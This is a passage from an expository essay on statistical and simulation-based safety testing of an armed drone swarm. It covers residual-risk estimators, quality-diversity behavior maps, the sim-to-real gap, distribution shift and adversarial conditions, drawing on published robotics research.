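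Software testers have the same problem with fuzzers that use feedback from earlier inputs to choose later ones. In Böhme's first study, the estimates were reasonably accurate on six programs even though the fuzzer adapted. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for random testing substantially understate the true risk when the fuzzer adapts, because the chance of discovering a particular error rises as the test goes on. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might need to test for orders of magnitude longer before the true risk is that low.

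Böhme and colleagues developed estimators to correct for this adaptive bias. These estimators are for fuzzing, though, and a map search with a severity score adapts differently, so a swarm tester would have to check them before relying on them.

Researchers haven't settled how to estimate coverage for software either. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* that existing estimates of how much code a fuzzer can reach tend to be too low. They set out to test a proposed rule that the estimates become reliable once the number of species seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. Their design compares feedback-guided fuzzing with purely random fuzzing, which has no adaptive bias, on artificial programs whose reachable code they know in advance.

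### Sorting a random sample into the map

The tester can avoid adaptive bias by keeping the search and the statistics separate.

1. She finishes the map and sets it aside.
2. She draws 10,000 new scenarios at random from the expected mix of missions and runs each one once with the fielded controller.
3. She sorts these runs into the map's cells by their descriptors. They don't replace stored runs, and the search doesn't breed from them.
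4. She counts the hazards, the cells with exactly one random run, and the random runs that landed in cells the search had left empty.

Because the search did not influence these runs, both formulas apply again. If no hazard occurred, the hazard rate is at most 0.0003 with 95% confidence, for this mix of missions in this simulator. If 12 cells hold exactly one run each, the chance that another random run lands in a cell that no run in the sample has reached is about 0.0012.

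The last count tests the search itself. Suppose four random runs land in cells that the search left empty. The search then missed something that happens in about four missions out of 10,000, so the search premise fails. The tester can add those scenarios to the map and continue the search from them, but she needs a fresh random sample to check the result. If no random run lands in an empty cell, the 3/n limit applies, and at most 0.03% of missions would end up outside the mapped cells. This limit gives coverage as a share of all the missions she expects.

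It would not tell her how many cells the swarm can reach. Böhme uses an estimator called Chao1 for the total number of species:

total ≈ S + f₁²/(2f₂)

where S is the number of species seen so far, f₁ is the number seen exactly once, and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. (The full formula has an additional factor close to 1 for large samples.) In his experiment, the estimated total was about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and 5,408 after a week, by which time the fuzzer had found 5,392.

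Suppose the random sample from the armed swarm occupies 140 cells, with 12 singletons and 9 cells that hold two runs. Chao1 gives 140 + 144/18 = 148 reachable cells, yet the search has already filled 230. The two results are compatible because the cells that only the search reached may be so rare that they barely affect a random sample. By the Good-Turing estimate, they together account for about 0.12% of missions. At 100 missions a day, that is about 44 missions a year, and some of those cells may contain the worst hazards. The search can show what happens in these cells, and random sampling can bound how often the swarm enters them.

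### Cells filled by luck

Lucky results can also fill cells, as Engebraaten and colleagues found when they retested their maps. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) warns that such results can make up most of the final collection when a search runs each solution only once.

Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Extract-QD Framework*, explain that lucky results also become harder to remove over time because only a luckier run can replace a lucky one, so the scores in the map drift away from what the solutions can normally do. In a batch of 128 runs, their method uses 96 to test new solutions and 32 to recheck stored ones. It takes the stored solutions out of the map, runs them again and puts them back wherever their updated averages belong. Each cell holds up to eight candidates, so another can take over if the best one moves to a different cell. The method did at least as well as the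 best earlier one on every standard task they tried.

In *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023) call a map full of lucky results "illusory". To correct this, they rerun each solution many times and place it in the map by its average result. They then alter the solutions to make each one more likely to land in its own cell. A designer who wants dependable behaviors should do this, but averaging can hide the rare run that a safety tester is looking for. Flageat and colleagues' program keeps the result of every rerun, so the tester could look for the worst result instead of the average.

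*Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) tested a walking robot on each terrain 20 times, because slight changes in its starting position sometimes led to very different behavior on the same terrain. The search recorded a collision if the robot's pelvis hit the ground in any of the 20 runs. Twenty runs are likely to reveal only fairly frequent hazards. If drones leave their area in 3% of the runs of a scenario, there is a 46% chance of seeing it in 20 runs, and if they do so in 1% of runs, the chance is 18%.

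Noise can also change which behaviors a search finds. When Kaiser and Hamann evolved controllers on the larger board without sensor noise, 40% of the results were random dispersion, and the others included pairs, lines and clusters. When they gave each sensor reading a 15% chance of being wrong, every result was random dispersion. A search with perfect sensors can therefore find behaviors that noisy robots would not show, and may miss some that they would show.

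Repeated runs of one scenario don't count as independent missions either. If the tester draws 100 scenarios and runs each 100 times without a hazard, she has 10,000 clean runs but only 100 independent draws from the mix of conditions. If the hazard always occurs in some scenarios and never in others, the 3/n limit on the share of dangerous scenarios is 3%, compared with 0.03% for 10,000 independent draws.

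### What a worst-case guarantee would need

Shihab and Afrin also state what would be enough to limit the worst case. The tester needs a measure of distance between scenarios, a limit L on how much severity can change per unit of distance, and a covering radius r, the farthest that any possible scenario lies from a tested one. If no tested scenario has a severity above ε, then

worst severity ≤ ε + L · r

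For the armed swarm, suppose severity is again the farthest any drone got outside the boundary, and the worst tested scenario scores −25 because every drone stayed at least 25 meters inside. If severity can change by at most 200 meters per unit of distance between scenarios, and every possible scenario lies within 0.05 of a tested one, then no scenario can score above −25 + 200 × 0.05 = −15, so the drones always stay at least 15 meters inside.

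The calculation is simple, but its assumptions are hard to justify for a swarm. Severity may jump when a drone that could just hear its neighbors moves a meter farther away and loses contact, in which case no useful L exists. Noise is also a problem because the guarantee assumes that each scenario has one definite severity. Shihab and Afrin acknowledge that their 25-cell map of attacks on real grading models doesn't meet the distance requirement, since two attacks in the same cell may differ greatly.

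The number of runs needed also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Suppose each condition has a scale from 0 to 1, and the distance between two scenarios is their largest difference in any one condition. Keeping every possible scenario within 0.05 of a tested one then takes ten values per condition, tested in every combination. Six conditions need a million runs, which would take about 80 hours at the speed Engebraaten and colleagues achieved. Ten conditions need ten billion runs, which would take about 90 years at the same speed.

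## Whether simulated behavior appears in real swarms

Every figure so far, from the number of filled cells to the 3/n limit on the hazard rate, describes a simulated swarm. These figures apply to real drones only if the simulator premise holds, and experiments with real robots give good reasons to doubt it.

### Sources of the reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between how a controller behaves in simulation and on real robots. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, describes it as many smaller gaps, which arise wherever a simulator fails to reproduce a physical process accurately. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) lists the gaps that appeared when a swarm of e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots, moved from a simulator to a laboratory arena. They included changing light, uneven friction, sensor noise, communication delay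 and motors that didn't respond exactly as expected.

A drone's rotors push air downward, so another drone passing beneath it can suddenly lose height. A simulator that doesn't model airflow would never show this. Radio messages also get lost, especially when many drones transmit at once or a hill stands between them.

In a swarm, one robot's error affects what its neighbors do. Suppose the twenty armed drones fly in a line, and each sets its position by the drone ahead. If every follower reproduces 95% of the error in front of it, a one-meter error by the leader shrinks to 38 centimeters at the last drone, but at 105% it grows to 2.5 meters. A simulator that is slightly wrong about how a drone reacts can therefore show errors shrinking along the line when they would grow in the real swarm.

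Timing can differ too. In *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics* (2026), Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues ran the same behavior code on tabletop robots, small drones and large wheeled robots. In one behavior, the robots repeatedly move away from the group's center and back. A cycle took 7.6 seconds on the large robots, 12.0 on the tabletop robots and 26.9 on the drones. The robots change direction based on a counter that advances once per control step. The large robots and the drones both needed about 160 steps per cycle, but the controller ran 21 times a second on the large robots and 5.9 times a second on the drones.

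The same thing could happen with a safety timer. Suppose the armed drones stop searching after 200 control steps without a radio signal. In a simulator that runs the controller 20 times a second, they stop after 10 seconds. If the drones' processors manage only six steps a second, they stop after about 33 seconds.

### False alarms and missing hazards

Testing for a simulated hazard that real drones never have wastes only some flight time. But if the simulator can't produce a real hazard, such as a collision caused by airflow, the search will never find it, however long it runs, so the map can't support a claim that the swarm has no hazards.

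Most experiments take behaviors from a simulator and try them on robots. If 70 of 100 simulated behaviors appear on the robots, the other 30 were false alarms, but the experiment doesn't measure how many behaviors occur only on real robots. Still, when robots fail to do what the simulator predicted, they do something else, which may be a behavior the simulator missed.

In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), a controller meant to spread robots out made the real ones do something closer to gathering. The largest difference between simulation and reality in these experiments came from a collision-prevention layer on the real robots. The simulator did not model this layer properly, and in some missions the layer blocked contacts that were an acceptable part of the simulated behavior. Runtime assurance could change an armed swarm's behavior in the same way, so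 the tester has to include it in the simulator.

### Rankings that change on real robots

MAP-Elites keeps the highest-scoring run in each cell, so a map depends on the simulator ranking similar runs correctly. Ligot and Birattari (2018), in *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments*, call it rank inversion when one controller does better in simulation but another does better on robots.

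Differences in how well design methods perform in simulation can disappear on real robots. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) compared nine methods that evolve neural networks as robot controllers. Each method designed ten controllers for each of five missions, such as gathering on a black patch of floor, using up to 200,000 simulation runs per design. The team then tested the controllers on 20 e-puck robots. In simulation, all nine methods did significantly better than robots that moved at random. On the real robots, they did at most marginally better, and the differences among the nine disappeared.

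The real robots also clustered more than the simulated ones, mostly against the walls. Hasselmann and colleagues think the simulator modeled friction poorly, so simulated robots slid past one another where real ones got stuck. They add that real robots differ slightly from one another and that crowding made the discrepancies worse. A hazard such as massing on a decoy involves this kind of crowding.

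Robots that moved at random, however, behaved almost identically in simulation and reality. A tenth design method, Chocolate, which assembles controllers from a small set of ready-made behaviors, lost much less performance on the real robots. Hasselmann and colleagues conclude that the neural networks had adapted to details of the simulator that don't exist in reality. A simulator can therefore pass a check on ordinary behavior and still mispredict the behaviors that a long search selects.

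Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, examined whether a second simulator could stand in for reality. They collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, covering 45 missions, along with each controller's measured performance on real e-pucks. They ran every controller again in the simulator that its designers had used and in altered versions of it. One altered version was their own choice, because it had earlier reproduced the loss of performance seen on real robots. They drew others at random from a range of possible settings. For each prediction they calculated

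error = ((predicted performance − real performance) / real performance)²

An error of 1 means, for example, that the prediction was twice the real value. The researchers also checked how often each simulator correctly predicted which controller in a pair did better on robots, using 43,520 pairs.

| Simulator used for the prediction | Median error | Better controller picked |
|---|---|---|
| The one used for design | 1.0 | 47% |
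| Altered version chosen by hand | 0.26 | 54% |
| Altered version drawn at random | 0.41 | 51% |

The original simulator picked the better controller slightly less than half the time. The altered version did better mainly on pairs from different kinds of design method, where it was right 67% of the time, compared with 46% for pairs from the same kind. This is a concern for MAP-Elites, which compares runs with similar behavior.

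The simulator's accuracy also depended heavily on the type of controller. For evolved neural networks, the median error in the original simulator was nearly 26, meaning it predicted about six times the real value. For controllers designed by people, the median error was 0.08, meaning the prediction was within about 30% of the real value. If engineers wrote the armed swarm's controller by hand, the simulator may predict its behavior fairly well. But these figures measure errors in predicting mission success, and a simulator can predict that accurately and still be wrong about rare hazards.

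When Ligot and Birattari used the altered simulator to design new controllers, the evolved neural networks lost 86% of their simulated performance on real robots, compared with 81% for networks designed in the original, so the altered simulator was not a better model of the world. It seems to be useful because it differs from the original, and a controller that depends on the details of one simulator tends to do worse in another.

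### Discovered behaviors on real robots

Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues tested a behavior search more directly by running controllers found with novelty search on eight small wheeled robots. Before the test, they replaced the original infrared sensor, which missed half of the robots 25 centimeters away, with a laser sensor. They also added shields so that robots could bump into each other without jamming, and adjusted the simulated friction until collisions looked right. The robots could move at 20 centimeters a second, but they were limited to 9 because faster robots did not sense each other in time.

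Of the 30 controllers with a recognizable pattern, about 70% produced it on the real robots at the first attempt, and 27 did so within three attempts. The team then repeated the search in a simulator without most of these adjustments. This time, 18 controllers had a pattern, but only four produced it on the real robots at the first attempt and five within three. Calibration greatly reduced the false alarms, at least for simple robots in a small arena. The team judged success by the overall pattern and did not compare the paths of individual robots, but a safety tester would care if even a single drone left its boundary.

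The calibration method also makes simulated robots less capable than real ones and exaggerates difficulties that are hard to model, on the theory that a behavior that works under a handicap should work without one. This suits designers, but in a safety test the handicap could hide a hazard. For example, if the simulated radios lose far more messages than the real ones, a false report of a target might reach only three or four simulated drones, while in the field it would reach all twenty and they would mass on the decoy.

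The same calibration has since worked on other wheeled robots, though unevenly. In *Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (2025), diffusion, in which robots spread out, appeared in every trial with real robots. Milling also appeared, but over a narrower range of settings than in simulation. A tester who knew only that the simulator predicted diffusion correctly could have trusted its milling predictions too much.

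### The cloakroom at four levels of realism

*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used the cloakroom from AERoS for a rare comparison of one swarm in a formal model, in two simulators and with real robots. Five robots had to find three carriers in a room 3.7 meters square and take them to a delivery area. They were supposed to stay out of a red zone in front of the fire exit and enter the amber zone around it only one at a time.

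The team ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, 10 in a detailed one and 5 with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They also built a formal model of the swarm as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them, and used software to check every path through the model.

The robots broke the fire-exit rule at all four levels. Here simulation supported the finding claim well, although the violation wasn't hard to find, because the robots moved at random and nothing kept them away from the exit. The amounts differed much more:

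| Average time per trial | Detailed simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

If the rule had allowed 20 seconds of crowding in the amber zone, the swarm would have passed in the detailed simulator and failed in reality. Because the robots move at random and there were only five real trials, some of the difference may be chance. Abeywickrama and colleagues expect the difference to shrink over many trials, but they think running that many physical tests would be too expensive.

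The formal model's probabilities came from the simulators' data, so it could not be used to correct the simulators. Software can check every path through such a model and prove that a hazard is absent from it, but the proof applies to the real swarm only if the model's probabilities and states are right.

### How illumination can make the gap worse

An illumination search looks for unusual behavior, which simulator errors readily produce. In *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013), Mouret, Koos and Doncieux explain that an optimization algorithm will use any modeling error that raises the score, whereas an engineer who knows a simulator's limits avoids relying on what it models badly.

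Their example is a four-legged robot whose gait depends on two settings. The best gaits from ten searches covered an average of 1,294 millimeters in ten seconds in simulation, but only 411 on the real robot. The team then tried 5,500 combinations of the two settings in simulation and on the robot. The simulation had four separate regions of fast gaits, but the real robot had only one important one. The simulator was accurate in part of that region, but a search that relies on simulation alone can just as easily end up in a region where gaits are fast only in simulation.

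A search for variety is meant to reach all such regions. Huber, Hélénon and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization for Sim2real Transfer of Automatically Generated Grasping Datasets*, used three quality diversity methods to find ways for robot arms to pick up objects. All 7,183 grasps they tried on real arms had succeeded in simulation, but only 34% succeeded in reality. Some simulated grippers had lifted an object by pushing into it, and others had held a padlock by a part that the real padlock doesn't have. The experiment used single arms, but similar errors occur in swarm searches. The milling and wall following that Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues could not reproduce depended on simulated robots sliding past obstacles without friction.

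For a tester who scores runs by severity, such errors can do more than waste flight time. Suppose a bug throws a simulated drone 200 meters outside the boundary in 1% of scenarios. If the search runs 100 scenarios in one cell, the chance that at least one triggers the bug is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

That run scores higher than a genuine crossing of 40 meters, so it replaces the genuine crossing in the map. After engineers fix the bug, the tester has to repeat the search, or at least rescore the logs of the runs that the bug didn't affect.

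Exploitation can also be useful because it exposes a simulator's mistakes. Huber and colleagues suggest using diverse searches to find a simulator's main weaknesses so that engineers can correct them. But a search can only find errors that add unrealistic behavior to the simulation. If the simulator doesn't model airflow, no scenario will include a drone losing height in the air pushed down by another drone above it, and nothing on the map will look wrong.

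### Altered simulators

The tester can run each scenario in several altered simulators as well as the original. Huber and colleagues did this with their grasps, using 100 simulated trials with random errors in the object's position, the arm's joints and the friction. On one arm, randomly chosen grasps worked 44% of the time. The five that scored best in the altered trials worked 60% of the time, and grasps from a new search that favored robustness to these errors worked 84%.

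Designers test behaviors in altered simulators and discard those that don't survive the changes. A safety tester should instead investigate a hazard even if it appears in only a few versions. If drones leave their area in two of 30 altered simulators, those two may resemble reality more than the other 28. Using about 30 versions seems reasonable, since Ligot and Birattari found that their predictions stopped improving at about that number. Varying the weather or the number of decoys is a separate exercise because it changes the mission, not the simulator's assumptions.

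Altered simulators usually share the structure of the original. Ligot and Birattari suggest varying other parameters besides noise and using models that are built differently. Two simulators built by separate teams would be less likely to omit the same thing, although both teams might leave out airflow to save computing time.

### Models fitted to robot data

Engineers can also correct a simulator with measurements from real robots, as Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues did. In *Simulate Less, Expect More*, Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2023) keep the simulator simple and revise it alongside experiments with the real swarm. They revise it only when a difference between simulation and reality matters to the behavior they want. They used this approach to make real robots mill. It suits designers, who know which behavior they want, but a tester looking for unknown hazards can't tell beforehand which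 differences matter.

Fitting a model to data also leaves an error that researchers have to measure. *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (2026) compared how many goals a robotic guppy reached per trial in simulation and in a tank with live fish. It measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set of results would have to shift to match the other. For the best fish model, the distance between simulation and tank was 7.8. When a controller ran repeatedly in the model it was trained in, the distance between runs was at most 1.22, so chance variation explains little of the gap.

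The data for such a fit come mostly from ordinary operation. Flights in which drones keep their distance provide no data on airflow at close range, so a model that matches them perfectly could still be wrong about a near-collision. To model hazards, engineers would need measurements from dangerous situations, such as unarmed drones flying close together or losing radio contact.

### Predicting where the simulator is right

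Mouret and colleagues instead leave the simulator as it is. Their transferability approach uses a few trials on the real robot to estimate how well simulation matches reality for each solution. During a search over 200 generations, the program periodically picked the gait that differed most from the others to test on the robot, and about ten trials were enough. The search favored gaits that were both fast and likely to transfer. The chosen gaits covered similar distances in simulation and reality, and they beat those from the other methods on the real robot, although they weren't the fastest possible.

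This method keeps a search away from regions where the simulator is unreliable, but those are the regions a safety tester has most reason to worry about. She can leave the search unrestricted and use the method's predictions to mark each cell of the map as trustworthy or not. If the search finds no hazard in an untrustworthy cell, the assurance case should treat the absence of the hazard as unsupported. Ten trials were enough for a gait with two settings, but a swarm of twenty drones would probably need many more.

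*From exploration to control* (2019) points out that a large repertoire of simulated actions can help a robot cross the reality gap, because another action may work if the expected one fails. This helps an operator who needs one working behavior, but harmless behaviors elsewhere in the map don't remove a hazard.

### Tests on real drones

Running the search on real robots would avoid the simulator. *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning* (2023) did this with a four-legged robot, which built up a collection of controllers without human intervention. For the armed swarm, 200,000 ten-minute flights, about as many runs as Engebraaten and colleagues simulated, would take 3.8 years of continuous flying, and some would end in crashes.

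A more practical choice is to simulate the whole map and fly selected cells with dummy weapons. These flights can confirm a hazard, but they give much weaker evidence that a map showing no hazards is correct. If ten randomly chosen cells all behave as predicted, up to 26% of the map's cells could still behave differently, at 95% confidence.

Clean simulations add less to the evidence from clean flights than one might expect. By the 3/n rule, 100 clean flights drawn from the expected mix put an upper limit of about 3% on the hazard rate without any simulation. Ten thousand clean simulated missions give a limit of 0.03%, but only for the simulated swarm. Airflow could give the real drones a hazard rate of 2%, and a tester would still have a 13% chance of seeing no hazard in 100 flights, however many missions had been simulated.

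To justify a limit below 3%, she needs evidence that the simulator reproduces the causes of the hazard. Flights can provide some of it if she compares measurements, such as how close the drones came to the boundary, as well as whether any crossed it. If the real drones typically come 30 meters closer to the boundary than the simulated ones in the same scenarios, she should not trust a map whose worst run stays only 25 meters inside it.

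## Conditions and opponents that were not in the search

Even if simulated drones always did what real ones would do in the same situation, the absence claim would still need the conditions premise, which is that the search included the conditions the swarm will meet in service. This matters because the same controller can produce very different collective patterns in different conditions.

### One controller, several patterns

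Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025), in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, flew ten small drones outdoors. Each drone steered by two of its neighbors. One setting determined how strongly it turned to match their heading, and another how strongly it turned toward them. With weak matching, the drones formed a loose group that pointed in all directions. With strong matching, they flew as a school, nearly all in the same direction. The change between the two patterns was sharp. In simulation, twenty drones needed a matching setting about twice as high as ten drones did to fly as a school. Engineers who tune a controller on ten drones and then deploy twenty could therefore get the loose group, even with the same software.

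Crowding rules out some patterns. Kaiser and Hamann evolved controllers for 100 simulated robots on boards of 20 sizes, where the robots filled between 11% and 83% of the squares. On the most crowded boards, the robots could barely move and formed only two patterns, both dense groups. Lines, pairs and dispersed arrangements became more common as the boards grew. A narrow valley that crowds drones together could change their behavior in a similar way.

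Sometimes the starting positions decide the outcome. *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation* (2021) studies one-bit robots that are supposed to gather in a cluster. It proves that when their sensors have a limited range, every controller has a starting arrangement from which the robots never gather, even though a chain of robots in sight of one another connects the whole group. A search that never tried such an arrangement could fill a map with successful gatherings. According to *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors* (2024), researchers don't yet fully know which conditions robots need for milling.

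Many swarms cope well with changed conditions. In *EgoSwarm* (2026), researchers discarded 30% of the messages between robots and delayed the rest by an extra tenth of a second. The robots completed 60 of 90 trials, compared with 65 of 90 under normal conditions, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These figures cover only successes, and a tester would also want to know what the robots did in the 30 failed trials.

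Robustness in one controller is also weak evidence about another. *Emergent Cooperative Thermoregulation in Lunar Swarm Robotics* (2026) describes controllers that worked in swarms of 20, 30 and 40 robots without retraining. But when the researchers disabled one sensor reading at a time in three of these controllers, losing the temperature of neighboring robots greatly affected one and hardly affected the other two.

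### A map sorted by conditions

Bossens and Tarapore measured how much performance a fixed controller loses when robots break down, and how much of that loss a map of alternative controllers can recover. Their method, Quality-Environment-Diversity (QED), produces the map mentioned earlier that sorts runs by their conditions. For each altered controller, it draws a random environment, such as 15 robots with short-range sensors in an arena with four obstacles, and runs the controller there 50 times.

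QED was tested on five tasks: gathering, spreading out, flocking, patrolling an arena and patrolling its walls. For comparison, three other maps were built for each task, sorting controllers by behavior. QED filled 4,094 of its 4,096 cells on average, and the other three filled about 1,091, 130 and 127. A nearly full map is unremarkable because the program chooses the environment and any controller can go into any cell. The map also holds a different controller in almost every cell, so it doesn't show how any one controller behaves across all the environments.

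To test recovery, the team gave each of ten simulated robots a random fault or none. Some robots had front sensors that were stuck or gave random readings, some had one or both wheels at half speed, and some were given the wrong positions for their neighbors. They drew 250 combinations of faults and tried each on all five tasks. They first ran the controller that had done best under normal conditions, then searched the whole map for the one that did best with the faults.

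Faults reduced the normal controller's performance by a median of 23% to 25%, depending on the type of map. Choosing another controller from the map cut the loss to 8% to 12%, with the smallest loss for QED. The exception was flocking, where faults reduced the normal controller's performance by 60% to 100%, and even the best replacements reached only about a fifth of the highest performance seen. Bossens and Tarapore suggest that two robots with different broken wheels can't move together unless they run different controllers, but every robot in these swarms ran the same one.

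For the armed swarm, the losses before recovery matter most because they show what happens to a fixed controller. The task most like flying in formation had the largest losses. Bossens and Tarapore also found no direct relation between the type of fault and the size of the loss, so a tester can't easily tell beforehand which combinations of faults to try. Ten identical robots, each with one of seven faults or none, can have 19,448 combinations, and twenty can have 888,030.

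The recovery results provide little evidence about safety because they measure how well simulated robots did their tasks. A swarm could patrol at 92% of its former level while some of its members strayed outside their area. The recovery figures also depend on the assumption that the swarm can find the best replacement controller without any penalty for searching. A real swarm could try only a few controllers, as Bossens and Tarapore acknowledge, and an armed one would be trying them in flight with weapons on board.

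### How much a shift can raise the hazard rate

The 3/n limit applies to the mix of conditions from which the tester drew her runs. If the swarm meets a different mix in service, its hazard rate can rise, but only by a limited amount:

rate in service ≤ rate in testing + d

Here d is the total variation distance between the two mixes, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of scenarios. It is also the smallest share of missions one would have to replace to turn one mix into the other.

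| Radio contact | Share of test missions | Share of missions in service |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 75% |
| Patchy | 15% | 15% |
| None | 5% | 10% |

The distance is half the sum of the differences, (5% + 0% + 5%)/2 = 5%, or 0.05.

To see why the bound holds, let f(s) be the chance that scenario s leads to the hazard. The hazard rate in service minus the rate in testing is

Σ (service share of s − test share of s) · f(s), summed over all scenarios

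Only scenarios that become more common in service can raise this sum. Because f(s) is at most 1, they can't add more than the total increase in their shares, which is d.

After 10,000 clean random runs, the tester's upper limit on the hazard rate is 0.0003. With a distance of 0.05, the limit in service is 0.0003 + 0.05 = 0.0503. At 100 missions a day, that would allow about 1,840 hazards a year instead of 11. A million clean runs on the same mix would reduce the first term to 0.000003, but the limit would still be just over 0.05.

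The hazard rate reaches this limit only if the hazard occurs on every added mission. If the tester knows that the added missions are the ones without radio contact, she can run 150 of those. If the hazard occurs on none of them, its rate without radio contact is at most about 2%, and the limit in service falls to 0.0003 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0013. But a tester who knew which missions were added could also have corrected the test mix.

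A shift can make a system safer. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) derives a similar limit from a different measure of distance and tests it on a simulated running robot. When the robot faced less random variation than in the test runs, the original guarantee became more reliable, even though the distance was above zero.

To calculate d, the tester needs to know the conditions in service, which she can only guess at before deployment. In an experiment in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), the estimated distance between the assumed and the actual distribution of runs was about 0.129. A shift that large would raise the limit for the armed swarm to about 13%.

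An estimate of d can also miss changes in conditions the tester didn't record. Suppose she records wind speed and the number of decoys, and the enemy starts using a new kind of radio jammer. The mix of recorded conditions hasn't changed, so her estimate of d is zero even if the drones now behave differently. *Available Guardrails* (2026) describes the same problem in machine learning systems that decline to answer when they are unsure. If the mix of inputs stays the same but the correct answers change, reweighting the old test data by its inputs can't restore the guarantee.

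Large failures of this kind happen. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) examines software that decides which possible power-line failures engineers can skip when they check a grid for overloads. A safety certificate allowed at most 15% of the skipped cases to be unsafe. It held on one test grid, but on others the unsafe share was between 50% and 86%.

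### Opponents who choose the conditions

An enemy, unlike the weather, has a reason to create the conditions in which the swarm does worst. Suppose a certain arrangement of decoys always makes the drones mass on one of them, and the arrangement turns up by chance in one test mission out of 10,000. The tester then has a 37% chance of not seeing the hazard in 10,000 random runs. If the enemy discovers the arrangement and uses it on one mission in five, the hazard will occur 2,000 times as often in service as in testing. An average over expected missions is therefore the wrong measure for hazards that an enemy can trigger. The tester has to look for the worst scenario that the enemy could bring about.

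An opponent doesn't have to be strong in general to find such a weakness. Samvelyan and colleagues describe how Wang and colleagues trained programs that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a leading Go program, although human amateurs could easily beat those programs. TiZero, the soccer team that Samvelyan and colleagues tested, had a similar weakness. Its players always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an opponent who moved slowly with the ball got past three defenders and scored. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) attributes such weaknesses largely to overfitting, meaning that the programs had adapted too closely to the situations in their training.

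An enemy usually lacks the swarm's software and can't run millions of simulations of it. But an armed force that uses the same controller for months gives the enemy many chances to watch the swarm, and a captured drone might reveal the controller. A severity map would be even more useful to an enemy because it lists the conditions in which the swarm fails. The tester therefore has to guard the map.

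### Meetings with other autonomous systems

Friendly machines can also create untested conditions. *Lessons in Learning* (2025), by Josh Wallin for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, opens with a fictional case. A commander sends two loitering munitions, drones that wait in the air before diving at a target, against what seems to be an enemy tank. The drones come from different manufacturers. One identifies the object as an enemy tank, and the other classifies it with high certainty as a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming prevents a person from resolving the disagreement, and the batteries are running low.

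Each drone might have passed every test on its own. Wallin argues that a team of autonomous systems poses more risk than the sum of the risks from each, and that drones may fail to agree even when they can share what they have identified. When it announced the report, CNAS (2025) noted that human crews can rely on training, intuition and communication, whereas autonomous systems must be programmed in advance to coordinate. The report therefore recommends standards for behavior, such as rules that keep systems' movements and fire from interfering with one another, as well as standards for data links. It also calls for testing authorities to coordinate and for developers to use common simulation tools. Common tools would help with behavior maps, because a tester can't include another manufacturer's drones in a search unless she has a working model of their software.

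Swarms can also disturb each other simply by moving. In *Redirecting counter-moving swarms through collision*, Hindes, Prasad and colleagues (2026) simulated meetings between two flocks that each flew steadily alone. Some pairs separated on altered paths, while others merged and moved off together at a new velocity. *Interacting Swarm Sensing and Stabilization* (2021) describes a third outcome, in which two flocks mix and circle in a single mill. *Critical transition for colliding swarms* (2021) found that whether a mill forms depends partly on how the flocks approach each other. A map of each swarm flying alone would show none of these outcomes. If the armed swarm merged with another, it could leave its area even if every drone were working properly.

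When a single outside drone approached the simulated drones of Verdoucq and colleagues, the group needed a matching setting of about 0.3 to reach its full order, compared with 0.1 when undisturbed. The group typically turned, spread out briefly and recovered its order within seconds. Those few seconds of spreading out could carry an armed drone over the boundary if it was already close.

Swarms assembled from several manufacturers' drones have these problems from launch. In one mixed swarm that Mattson and colleagues simulated, half of the robots formed a mill and the other half followed its outer edge. Whenever the milling robots sensed the line of followers, they turned tightly inward, and the pattern collapsed and began again. Mixing also multiplies the number of swarms to test. Three manufacturers can supply twenty drones in 231 proportions, and testing each manufacturer's drones separately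 covers only three of them. Differences in software versions would add many more combinations.

### Covering more conditions

One remedy is to search a wide enough range of conditions to find where the swarm's behavior changes. Verdoucq and colleagues simulated a grid of values for their two settings, with ten runs at each point, and could see where one pattern changed to the other. A tester could do the same for a fixed controller by varying the number of working drones and the share of lost messages. If she expects to lose at most 10% of messages, she has a comfortable margin if the drones begin to scatter at 40% loss, but not if they begin to scatter at 12%.

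A grid like this varies only two conditions, and a third, such as wind, might move the point at which the drones scatter. It also leaves out anything that nobody thought to vary, which is a serious problem when engineers can't inspect how the software makes decisions. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing during development, warns that such "black box" components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios".

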